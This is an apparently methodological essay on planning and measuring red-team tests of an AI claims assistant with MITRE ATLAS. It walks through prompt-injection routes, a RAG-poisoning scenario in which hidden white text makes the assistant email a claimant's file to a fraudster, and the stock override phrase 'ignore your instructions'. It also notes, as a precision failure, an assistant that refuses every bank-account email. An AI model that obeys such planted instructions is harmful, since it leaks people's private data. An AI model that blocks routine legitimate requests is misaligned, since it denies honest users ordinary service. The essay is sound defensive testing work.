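Many people who plan with these catalogues already start with the system, as MITRE advises for ATLAS. *Turn Your Threat Model to Supermodel with ATT&CK* (Schechter, 2024) describes a process that follows the same order for ATT&CK, the older catalogue. In this process, the team also identifies the components that the system's main functions depend on, and uses ATT&CK alongside methods for working out attacks that nobody has yet observed.

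Shostack + Friends' *MITRE ATT&CK* suggests a more direct way to combine diagram and catalogue. The planner uses the matrix as a prompt for thinking about the system, asking where on the diagram each stage of an attack could happen. In the claims assistant, an attacker's instructions could enter through the inbox and persist in the index and memory, and data could leave through outgoing email.

ATLAS can also serve as a check at the end. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates ATLAS as the most comprehensive catalogue it reviewed for threats to models and their supply chain. A diagram can easily hide such threats. For example, the planner may have drawn the insurer's search function as a single box, although it contains a small model that a developer downloaded from a public website. The ATLAS technique AI Supply Chain Compromise would prompt the planner to find out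 who made that model and whether anyone could have tampered with it.

This reply refutes the claim that teams should do without the matrix. A day spent reading the insurer's filtered list of techniques is worthwhile if it reveals one serious attack the team had missed, and none of the five premises implies that the reading is a waste of time. Experiments are needed to find out whether seeing a list too early also narrows people's thinking.

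The final check works less well for harm without an attacker. The matrix has no cell for a handler who has stopped reading the documents, so the planner could go through every technique without noticing that the test for this is missing. The insurer could use ATLAS to check for attacks and a list of harms to check for everything else. Red teamers already use taxonomies of social as well as technical risks to organise their attacks and findings, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025).

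### What to test on a fixed budget

A team has time to read both lists but usually not to run every test they suggest. If the insurer has paid for ten days of work and the team spends one on the diagram and another on the matrix, eight are left for testing. The highest-priority attacks take five. In the last three days, the team could test several lesser techniques, or it could put errors into the assistant's summaries and see whether claims handlers notice them. Only the first option would increase matrix coverage, so a team that reports its progress that way has a reason to choose it, even if careless approvals would cost the insurer more than attacks using those techniques.

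The planner needs a way to compare the two. Sinha and colleagues, like MITRE, would weigh severity against likelihood. Microsoft prefers to set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood to decide how to respond, for example with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare ones. It points out that a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. That argument is weaker for a small system. If the insurer's assistant handles 1,000 messages a day, such a failure would happen about once every three years, and the insurer might reasonably spend its three days on something more common.

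ATLAS doesn't make this comparison for the planner. *CORTEX* (2025) describes it as a tool for threat intelligence rather than a scoring framework. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) builds scores on top of ATLAS. For each technique, people decide which of MITRE's mitigations are essential and which are optional. A program then examines the evidence that the system has them and rates how feasible the technique is. It calculates impact separately, so the planner can distinguish an easy attack with minor consequences from a difficult one that would be disastrous.

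This adds facts about the system to a plan based on the matrix, but it scores only ATLAS techniques. The study of claims handlers would have no score, so the planner would have to judge its value some other way.

A budget also limits whom the insurer can hire. Siva Kumar (2026) writes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist, regional or language knowledge that no single internal team has. Microsoft is therefore building a network of outside specialists for its red team. The insurer might need a Polish-speaking claims expert to tell when the assistant has misunderstood a claimant's description of an injury, and a prompt injection specialist to test the assistant's tools. The same person probably couldn't do both. If the insurer can afford only one of them, it has to choose which kind of harm to look for before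 testing starts.

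## Whether a technique marked as tested has been tested

A team that reports its progress as matrix coverage needs to test each technique only once to count it as covered. In the insurer's layer, the Navigator shows the same coloured cell for indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) whether someone sent one email and the assistant ignored it, or a specialist worked on the attack for a week and rewrote the message after every refusal.

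The result also affects what a reader can infer. One successful attack proves that the weakness exists, at least in the version the team tested, but one failed attack proves very little because the next attempt might work. The cells where the team found nothing are therefore the most misleading, and a client will probably read them as good news.

### What a green cell means in ATT&CK

In September 2026, MITRE's CTID published a way to measure the detection capability that a coloured cell in the ATT&CK matrix represents. It covers ATT&CK techniques, not attacks on AI systems. Many companies colour the matrix to show which techniques they would notice. A green cell usually means that they have at least one detection rule for the technique, which is a software search of computer logs that raises an alert when it finds a match. The rule's author tags it with a technique identifier, and this tag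 is often the only reason the cell is green.

Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks what marking a technique as tested proves. CTID worked on the question with six organisations, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Lloyds Banking Group. They divide each technique into implementations, which are behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. Two attacks are different implementations if they take different paths through the computer or need different interactions with it. Differences in incidental details, such as the attacker's file name, don't count.

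Feffer's example is the scheduled task (T1053.005), in which an attacker makes Windows run a program at a set time. The attacker can create the task with PowerShell, with the command-line program `schtasks.exe`, from a task definition in an XML file, or by editing the Windows Registry directly. These methods have the same result but leave different traces, so a rule that looks for `schtasks.exe` will miss an attacker who edits the Registry.

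If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two of them, Feffer reports implementation coverage of 2/8. On the usual heatmap, that company and a company whose rules detect all eight would both have a green cell.

The fraction depends on which implementations are listed. CTID compiled its catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small attack scripts, and used a language model to standardize the material. The denominator leaves out any implementation that nobody has written down, so 8/8 would mean that the company detects every method in the catalogue, but an attacker might still use one that isn't listed.

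#### Robustness and precision

A rule can detect an implementation today and miss it tomorrow because the attacker changed something trivial. Feffer therefore also measures robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal that a rule relies on. An earlier version of the project, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), has five levels:

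| Level | What the rule relies on |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Values that change easily, such as a file's name |
| 2 | Features of a tool that the attacker brings |
| 3 | Features of a tool that is already on the machine |
| 4 | Behaviour that some implementations of the technique need |
| 5 | Behaviour that the technique cannot do without |

Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. It often conflicts with making the signal hard to evade. An attacker who wants a scheduled task has to create one, but ordinary software creates them too, so a rule that reported every new task would give the security team too many false alarms. A rule that matches one known malicious file name would rarely raise a false alarm, but the attacker could evade it by renaming the file.

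CTID's Detection Coverage Calculator automates these measurements. It reads detection rules in the format of Sigma, an open project with a public collection of more than 3,000 rules. For each rule, the tool identifies the log fields used, looks up standard scores for those fields' robustness and precision, and compares the rule with the catalogue of implementations.

#### Evidence from real rules

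*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), examines 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. It concludes that the rules' ATT&CK mappings alone do not show the depth or quality of the coverage. CTID was testing its own method on a single family of logs, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is elsewhere.

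*Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a larger study that supports this. The researchers examined 14,652 detections and found that 47 per cent needed fixing, and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps. The 47 per cent figure depends heavily on what they counted as needing a fix.

Before anyone measured the problem, Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card* warned that detecting one instance of a technique doesn't show how well a company would detect its other variations. Forrester would rather hear that a company can detect a particular tool used by a particular attacker known to target its industry. That claim is narrower than "we cover Process Injection", but someone can check it.

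*Part 13* (2024), from the security company SpecterOps' series on detection, shows why one test case is not enough to count a technique as tested. It compares two public Sigma rules for session enumeration, in which an attacker finds out who is logged in to which machine. One rule depends on details of a particular tool and the other on the behaviour. A tester who tried only that tool could see both rules raise an alert and conclude that they were equally good. With a second tool that behaved the same way but lacked those details, only the behaviour-based rule would raise an alert.

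### What carries over to attacks on AI

Someone writing a detection rule wants to know whether the defender would see an attack, while a red team wants to know whether the attack would work. The idea of an implementation still applies to both, because a technique includes many possible actions and each test tries one of them.

Counting the implementations is harder for attacks on language models. Windows has a limited number of ways to create a scheduled task. The number of ways to word a malicious instruction has no such limit, so a catalogue of wordings would never be complete. But the routes by which text can reach the model are limited, and a planner can read them off a diagram of the system. For the claims assistant, instructions from an outsider could arrive in:

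- the text of an email
- the text of an attachment, such as an invoice
- writing in a photograph of the damaged car
- a document from an older claim, which the assistant retrieves from its index
- a note that the assistant saved in its memory during an earlier claim

If the testers have only put instructions in the text of an email, implementation coverage for this technique is 1/5, even though its cell is marked as tested.

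Counting five routes is a judgement. If the assistant's software turns attachments into plain text and pastes them below the email, a planner could reasonably merge the first two routes and report 1/4. Another planner might separate PDF files from spreadsheets because different programs read them. The fraction also gives each route the same weight, although instructions in the index can affect other people's claims and those in an email may affect only the sender's. Listing the routes by name beside the fraction is safer because readers can then see which ones the team left out.

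When an attack fails in a test, the tester should find out what stopped it and write that in the cell's comment, because a weak defence and a robust one can give the same result. Suppose the team's attempts to make the assistant email another claimant's file (AML.T0086) all fail. A filter might be blocking messages that contain "ignore your instructions", which an attacker could avoid by using a different phrase. That defence resembles a level 1 rule. Or the mail server might send messages only to the claimant's registered address, which blocks a step the attack needs, however the prompt is worded.

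Precision also matters, because an assistant that refused every email about a bank account would pass many of the insurer's tests but be of no use to an honest garage that had changed banks. The team can check this by sending ordinary claims along with the attacks and counting how many of those claims the assistant handles correctly.

A detection rule normally matches the same log entry every time, so one test is usually enough. Language models are less consistent, so for attacks on AI a fraction such as 1/5 also needs the number of attempts on each route, which CTID's fractions don't include.

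Some ATT&CK users want to record more detail than implementations. At MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* conference in October 2025, Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group argued that companies should record procedures, the specific steps an attacker took, in a common structure. Such records would suit a red team that wants to repeat a test exactly, but they are less suitable for measuring coverage because every change of wording would create another procedure.

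### How scanners fill the cells

Many teams use a scanner for the first pass. This is a program that sends a system hundreds of hostile messages and evaluates the replies. Promptfoo and DeepTeam both offer ATLAS presets, which are ready-made groups of checks for each tactic. Because each preset is for a whole tactic, its results don't show which techniques to mark as tested. If the Persistence preset finds no problem, someone still has to look up what it sent before marking RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) or memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000) as tested.

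Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* lists all sixteen tactics. It has checks for fifteen and marks AI Model Access as a coverage gap, which is more honest than leaving the row out. Further down, however, the same page promises that one configuration tests a system "against all MITRE ATLAS tactics". DeepTeam's *MITRE ATLAS*, in a version from January 2026, has presets for only six tactics. The two tools' checks for four of those tactics compare with the ATLAS meaning as follows:

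| Tactic | What the attacker does, in ATLAS | Promptfoo's checks | DeepTeam's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information to plan an attack | Disclosure of competitive information, internal policies, the system prompt and user roles | Nearly the same |
| Resource Development | Makes, buys or steals what the attack will need | Help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons | Help with illegal activity; five custom checks |
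| AI Attack Staging | Prepares the attack on the model, for example by training a substitute | Hidden characters, excessive agency, hallucination, indirect prompt injection | Excessive agency, hallucination, indirect prompt injection |
| Exfiltration | Steals data or models | Leaks of personal data and prompts, hidden characters, indirect prompt injection | Similar, plus intellectual property |

The checks for Exfiltration fit the tactic well. The checks for Reconnaissance cover what an attacker can learn by questioning the assistant, but not what an attacker could learn elsewhere. MITRE's description of Reconnaissance includes information about the victim's AI capabilities and research efforts, which an attacker might find in a conference talk.

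#### Resource Development

The fit is worst for Resource Development (AML.TA0003), the ATLAS tactic that covers the attacker's own preparation. The fraudsters who bought customised phones and a virtual-camera application to fool the tax system's face recognition did so before they approached the system, and no message to the system could have shown whether they would succeed.

Promptfoo's page defines the tactic in much the same way, but its preset tests something else. According to Promptfoo's *LLM vulnerability types*, the preset's three checks look for content about cybercriminal activities, illegal drug use or trade, and weapons. The cybercrime check is somewhat related to the tactic, since an attacker could ask the insurer's own assistant to write a phishing email. It's hard to see how the insurer could learn anything about someone's preparations for an attack on the claims inbox from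 the assistant's refusal to discuss drugs.

DeepTeam interprets the same column differently. Its preset also tests whether the system will help with illegal activity, but its stated strategy includes checking whether the system accepts or stores poisoned inputs that could influence it later. That would be a valuable test of the claims assistant, although in ATLAS it belongs mostly under Persistence. The preset's five custom checks are named Execution, Persistence, Defense Evasion, Discovery, and Command and Control. These are all other ATLAS tactics, and DeepTeam has no presets for them.

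The insurer could run both scanners on the same day and get opposite results for Resource Development, though neither would be testing what MITRE means by the tactic. If the assistant refused to discuss drugs but added a false repair guide to its index, Promptfoo's preset would report a pass and DeepTeam's could report a failure.

#### One check in several columns

Promptfoo includes its check for indirect prompt injection in the presets for Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration. ATLAS places prompt injection only under Execution. Promptfoo's choice makes some sense, because an injection can serve several purposes in one attack. But a team that coloured the matrix from the presets would show a single weakness, or a single pass, in three columns.

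A tool's documentation can also define an identifier differently from ATLAS. Promptfoo's page describes AML.T0020 as the manipulation of fine-tuning data or of the sources a model searches, but ATLAS gives the poisoning of those sources a separate identifier, AML.T0070 (RAG Poisoning). The difference matters for the insurer because it excluded AML.T0020, as it trains no models, while RAG Poisoning is one of its more important tests.

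Berk Kandemir of IBM made a related complaint about ATT&CK at the same conference as Purnell. Kandemir argued that most security vendors promise to simulate the full matrix but supply small scripts that do not reflect real attack chains. According to Kandemir, automation does worst at Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access, because success there depends on things like building trust with an employee or noticing an obscure service. The talk drew on red-team success stories, which are bound to favour human testers.

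Scanners are still useful for sending many messages with little effort. When the team fills in the layer, it should ignore the preset's name and choose each technique by reading what the check sent, as it would for its own findings. Checks that match no technique, such as the one about drugs, can go in a separate list.

### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose the team sends ten malicious emails to the claims assistant and all ten fail. How often might the attack still work?

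Let `p` be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is `1 - p`. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all `n` of them fail is `(1 - p)^n`. The larger `p` is, the less likely an unbroken run of failures becomes. The usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of `p` that would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time:

`(1 - p)^n = 0.05`, so `p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)`

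For ten attempts, `0.05^(1/10)` is about 0.741, so the limit is about 26 per cent. For a hundred attempts, the limit is about 3 per cent.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by `n` gives nearly the same answer. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate. After ten failures that rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from one in five.

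By the same formula, an attack with a success rate at the limit of 26 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance is the same for a 3 per cent success rate and a hundred attempts. So even if every attempt in a test fails, however long the test, the attack could still be one that would probably succeed if a criminal tried as many times as the testers did. A criminal can send a hundred emails for almost nothing, so the insurer also needs a way to detect the failed attempts that come before a success.

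#### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Tests of AI systems often break these assumptions. An assistant with memory can carry the effects of one attempt into the next, so the team restores a clean copy between attempts.

Repeated messages are a less obvious problem. A team might write ten messages and send each one ten times, for a hundred attempts. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same message, the ninety repeats add no information, and the upper limit is 26 per cent, as for ten attempts, instead of 3 per cent. If its answers vary a little, the limit is somewhere between those figures. The report should therefore give the number of different messages as well as the number of attempts.

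The limit also applies only to messages like those the team sent. If one tester wrote all ten using a favourite trick, a hundred more from the same person would give little evidence about an attacker who uses a different trick.

#### Spreading attempts and comparing versions

With a hundred attempts available, the team could make them all through the text of emails. If every attempt failed, the upper limit on that route's success rate would be 3 per cent, but the team would know nothing about the other four routes. Twenty failed attempts on each route would give a limit of 14 per cent for each, or about 21 per cent if the team wants 95 per cent confidence in all five limits together. The second plan gives higher limits but will usually be more informative, because an attacker can choose the weakest route.

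Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. The assistant gave out the false bank account in 6 of 20 attempts. If it does so in 2 of 20 after an update, the measured success rate has fallen from 30 to 10 per cent, but a difference at least this large would appear nearly a quarter of the time even if the update had changed nothing. Readers can't judge this from a layer that stores only the percentages, because 10 per cent could be 2 attempts out of 20 or 200 out of 2,000.

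### When the attacker adapts

More repetitions would not help if real attackers send messages that the team never thought of. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that adapt to the defence by learning from each attempt. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero for the attacks they tried, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

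| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two that add instructions to the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| One that trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% |

Three of four detectors that screen messages for attacks let through more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks, and the best let through 71 per cent. Knowledge of one defence raised the attack's success rate against it from 76 to 95 per cent.

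Human attackers did better than an automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. However, one success by any participant was enough, and an insurer's ten-day engagement won't have 500 testers.

These rates don't measure the chance that a single email works. The researchers gave the attacker a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also used different tests for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Newer defences may be harder to break.

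The gap between the two columns is still a serious problem for anyone who fills in cells by testing with fixed messages. A team that repeated the fixed attacks ten thousand times would measure the 1 or 2 per cent very precisely but would still be wrong about what a determined attacker could do.

### What a cell should record

A more useful cell has one record for each route, with the number of attempts and successes, the effort behind the attack and the version of the system. This is what the insurer's cell for AML.T0051.001 might contain after a few days of testing:

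| Route | Attempts | Successes | Attacker effort | System version |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Text of an email | 100 | 0 | Ten prepared messages, ten times each; no knowledge of the defences | 3 November |
| Text of an attachment | 40 | 5 | One specialist for two days, rewriting after each refusal; knew how the email filter works; first success after nine hours | 10 November |
| Writing in a photograph | 0 | – | – | – |
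| Document from the index | 0 | – | – | – |
| Note in memory | 0 | – | – | – |

Implementation coverage is 2/5. The five successes show that instructions in an attachment can work. The specialist improved the message during the test, so the attempts weren't independent, and 5 out of 40 is not a good estimate of how often the attack will work in future. The nine hours are more informative, because they give the insurer some idea of how long the attack would take a skilled criminal.

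The hundred failed attempts using email text are weak evidence of safety, because the effort column lists only ten prepared messages and the specialist never tried this route. It would make sense to spend the next day of testing on email text or the index before adding another technique to the matrix.

The version column shows which results the team can combine. If the developers changed the assistant's instructions between 3 and 10 November, the hundred failures came from a system that no longer exists. The team can't add failures from before an update to those from after it. If there were fifty of each, only the later fifty count towards the new version's upper limit, which is about 6 per cent rather than 3.

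The Navigator can hold all this in its metadata, but a cell has only one colour. The team could colour a cell red after any success, and otherwise shade it by the share of routes tried. The client could then see from a pale cell that the team has started on a technique but still has routes to test.

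## Whether analysts give the same attack the same identifier

The case for ATLAS as a common language depends on different teams giving the same attack the same identifier. If they don't, searches will still miss cases, and a count of attacks by technique will partly reflect differences in how teams label attacks.

There appears to be no published study of how often independent analysts choose the same ATLAS identifier. The nearest evidence comes from ATT&CK.

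### How security products label the same threat

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, examines the detection rules of three commercial products and the public Sigma collection. The rules date from October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques:

| Rule set | Rules with a technique label | Techniques with at least one rule | Share of ATT&CK |
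|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Many of these rules have low priority. Coverage falls to 25 per cent for Splunk and 26 per cent for Elastic if we count only the rules they rate as high risk or above.

None of the commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers looked for the reasons in MITRE's descriptions, and found more than one for some techniques. They judged that the suggested detection methods work badly for 21 techniques, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Thirteen are used against systems that these products don't monitor. Nine depend on the software a particular customer uses, nine have vague detection advice, and eight take place on outsiders' systems, for example when an attacker studies a company's social media. The explanations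 come from the researchers rather than the vendors, but they suggest that a good product could leave much of the matrix uncovered.

Virkud and colleagues compared labels by searching the rules for named threats, such as malicious programs, software flaws and groups of attackers. They found 37 threats that at least two of the commercial products mention. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Overall, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5 per cent. For the nine threats that all three products mention, they agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

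The actual disagreement is probably smaller than in these figures. One product may have a rule for an attack group's phishing while another product has a rule for the same group's data theft, and those two rules should have different labels.

Rules that detect the same behaviour are better evidence. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious uses of `nslookup.exe`, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels its rule Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under Command and Control, while Splunk labels its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under Exfiltration. An investigator using Elastic might conclude that the attacker was trying to control the machine, and one using Splunk that the attacker was stealing data.

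In another case, a single command would set off rules in all three products. Elastic and Carbon Black label it as misuse of another user's access token, while Splunk labels it as use of the command interpreter and changes to a system process. Virkud and colleagues consider both sets of labels sensible. If they are right, asking analysts to be more careful won't remove the disagreement, because the techniques overlap.

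A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good. That is reasonable for someone investigating one alert, who can read the rule behind it, but it doesn't help someone comparing products by matrix coverage, since a vendor could change its coverage figure by relabelling a rule. Implementation coverage should be affected less, because it depends on what the rule detects.

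### Agreement between people who read the same report

The vendors wrote their rules separately. People agree more often when they label the same text from the same list of techniques.

Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

`kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people read 1,000 sentences and each marks 50 as describing phishing, with 34 sentences marked by both. They agree on 96.8 per cent of the sentences, mostly because both left them unmarked. Chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is about 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement. Yet of the 66 sentences that at least one of them marked, both marked only 34, or about half.

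Several research teams have reported such figures for ATT&CK labels. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, labelled single sentences, while Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTI2TTP*, labelled whole reports. The annotators in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) had an easier task because they only judged existing labels. *CTI-HAL* (2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, for reports about the hacking group APT29.

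| Dataset | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports | Kappa 0.68 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 150 reports | Kappa 0.76 |
| *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* | 147 existing technique labels in 25 reports | Kappa 0.67, with partial credit for near misses |
| *CTI-HAL* | Reports about APT29 | Alpha 0.70 |

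Ryan and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.68 only after labelling many sentences a second time, and 49 of their 114 techniques still scored below their target of 0.7. They ignored sub-techniques, which would have given the annotators more ways to disagree.

Kappa and the vendors' 12.5 per cent measure different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Still, companies that exchange threat reports, much like the vendors, each see different evidence and have no shared instructions beyond MITRE's definitions.

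### Language models as labellers

If every company used the same language model to label its reports, differences between human analysts would matter less. But the model would have to be accurate and give the same report the same labels each time.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model finds.

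Language models' F1 scores for labelling attacks vary widely. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on single sentences, and the best, DeepSeek-V2.5, scored 0.22. A smaller model reached 0.32 when the researchers gave it the most relevant ATT&CK definitions. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three models scored 0.71 on reports from sandboxes, which are closed environments for running suspicious software. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole reports, and it scored 0.58 when asked to reason step by step. It reached 0.87 with a longer procedure that separates finding behaviours from checking labels.

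These scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. Most of the models are also old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. The longer procedure doesn't reliably improve scores. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score only from 0.65 to 0.71, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.68 to 0.62 at the standard settings.

Models, like human analysts, often confuse similar techniques. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), this caused a third of the wrong labels, and about 79 per cent of those mistakes were between techniques with the same tactic. Wording can also mislead a model. In an example from Ryan and colleagues, a sentence describes an attacker who "staged" ransomware on several machines. A model labelled it Data Staged, which means gathering data before stealing it. The correct label was Ingress Tool Transfer, which means bringing a tool into the network.

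A labeller has to decide whether the evidence supports a technique, as well as know the definitions. In *A SoK for SoCs*, none of the three models found masquerading (T1036), which was a correct label for 21 of the reports. For ten other techniques, every model missed real cases and reported false ones.

There is less research on attacks on AI. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into OWASP's categories and treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence. This helps in choosing which cases a person should check, but all three models can make the same mistake.

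*SoK* (2026) presents PIAtlas, a catalogue of prompt injections that is separate from MITRE's ATLAS, and tests whether repeated runs of automated labelling agree. On 64 records, two runs gave identical sets of techniques 83 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 73 per cent when one run labelled four or eight records at once instead of one. Companies that share a model would therefore also have to agree on how to run it.

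### One poisoned document, several plausible identifiers

Suppose a fraudster sends the insurer a claim with a guide to repair costs attached. The guide contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to email the claimant's file to an outside address whenever it prices a new bumper. The insurer's software adds the guide to the index. A week later, an honest claimant asks about a bumper, and the assistant retrieves the guide and sends that person's file to the fraudster.

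| Step | Likely identifier | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster emails the guide to the inbox | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | None |
| The guide enters the index | AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | AML.T0093, which also appears under Persistence |
| The assistant retrieves the guide and obeys it | AML.T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051.002 Triggered prompt injection |
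| The assistant emails the file | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation; AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage |

#### When several identifiers are right

RAG poisoning, prompt injection and exfiltration through a tool are all correct labels here, because they describe different steps. Each can also happen without the others. A poisoned guide might contain false prices but no instructions, and an injection might arrive in an ordinary email and never enter the index. According to MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the tool that sends the data may be malicious, in which case the attacker may not need a prompt injection.

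An analyst can correctly report only one of the three identifiers, but the report will be hard to find. If three companies each choose a different identifier for the same attack, a search for any one identifier will find only one of the three reports.

#### When identifiers compete

Analysts may have to choose between identifiers that describe the same step. Sending the file by email fits AML.T0086 exactly, but it also fits AML.T0053, *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which covers any use of an agent's tools by an adversary. An analyst who thinks about the attacker's goal will choose AML.T0086, and one who thinks about the mechanism may choose AML.T0053. Using both is defensible, but then one email counts as two techniques. Oddly, MITRE grades AML.T0086 as Realized and the broader AML.T0053 as only Demonstrated, although most real cases of AML.T0086 should also be cases of AML.T0053.

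The choice between Indirect and Triggered prompt injection is harder because the bumper attack fits both. Indirect refers to how the instructions reach the model, in this case through a document, and Triggered refers to what sets them off, in this case somebody asking about a bumper.

MITRE's case studies show that even one organisation can label similar steps differently. AML.CS0024 is the worm that spread between email assistants. In AML.CS0035, a researcher posted a malicious message in a public Slack channel, Slack's AI assistant indexed it, and the assistant obeyed it when another user asked for a stored key. MITRE labels them as follows:

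| Step | Email worm (AML.CS0024) | Slack message (AML.CS0035) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious text enters the index | AML.T0053, under Execution | AML.T0070, under Persistence |
| The assistant retrieves the text and obeys it | AML.T0051.002, Triggered | AML.T0051.001, Indirect |

The second difference may exist because an incoming email starts the worm, while a user's question starts the Slack attack. The first is harder to explain. The worm's record uses the Triggered variant, which MITRE created in November 2025, eight months after RAG Poisoning. MITRE must therefore have edited the record when the better label was already available. AML.T0053 may be left over from when that identifier meant LLM Plugin Compromise.

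Small differences like these can leave two analysts with few identifiers in common. Suppose one labels the bumper attack AML.T0070, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0086, and the other labels it AML.T0093, AML.T0051.002, AML.T0053 and AML.T0086. Both lists are reasonable, but they share only one of six identifiers. If a search treats the two kinds of prompt injection as the same technique, they share two of five.

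### What consistent labels cost

#### Written decision rules

A team can decide in advance which identifier to use for recurring cases. For example, the insurer could use AML.T0086 whenever data leaves through a tool, and AML.T0053 only when the agent uses a tool for something else.

PIAtlas has a rule of this kind for hidden text. It treats text that people can't see but the model reads normally, such as the fraudster's white text, as a delivery method, and it doesn't classify delivery methods. It counts encoded text and invisible characters that reach the model as obfuscation. ATLAS covers both white text and encoded text with one technique, LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068). Both approaches are workable, but a company that follows PIAtlas will report less obfuscation than one that follows ATLAS.

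A rule also has to suit its purpose. *CTIFoundry* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that answers test questions about ATT&CK. The agent must give exactly one technique, even when two seem equally good, because each question has one correct answer and a second guess lowers the score. That rule would discard most of the useful information if analysts applied it to the whole bumper attack. It would work better if they applied it to each step.

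Writing the rules might take a day, but someone has to check them against every monthly release of ATLAS. Private rules also do little to help different companies choose the same identifiers. Virkud and colleagues suggest that MITRE give more guidance on interpreting ATT&CK and explain how overlapping techniques relate. ATLAS users would benefit from similar guidance.

#### Double labelling

In double labelling, a second analyst chooses identifiers without seeing the first analyst's choices, and the two then discuss any differences. This finds careless mistakes and shows which decision rules are missing.

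Getting analysts to agree on labels can take a lot of work. Ryan and colleagues first compared labels on a tenth of their sentences. They then relabelled 981 sentences, nearly half the dataset, checked a tenth of those, and met to settle the remaining disagreements. The insurer's forty findings were few enough to label twice. A company with thousands of reports would probably check a sample and concentrate on the techniques analysts disagree on most.

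#### Quoting the evidence

The labelling procedure for the bank account finding already puts the evidence before the identifier. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar step in software, where each behaviour is tied to a short passage of the report before a model chooses a technique. Without that step, precision fell by about 9 percentage points and recall by about 18. Human analysts may not benefit as much, but readers can at least check the label against the quoted passage.

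The full procedure is slower and costs more than asking the model a single question. With a human analyst, the bigger problem may be confidentiality. The evidence for the bumper attack includes a claimant's file, so the insurer would have to remove personal details before sharing it.

#### Describing the chain of steps

Two analysts who choose different identifiers can still see that they mean the same attack if both describe its steps in order, as MITRE's case studies do. The case study of the Slack attack has eight steps, starting with the researcher writing text to match a search for the key.

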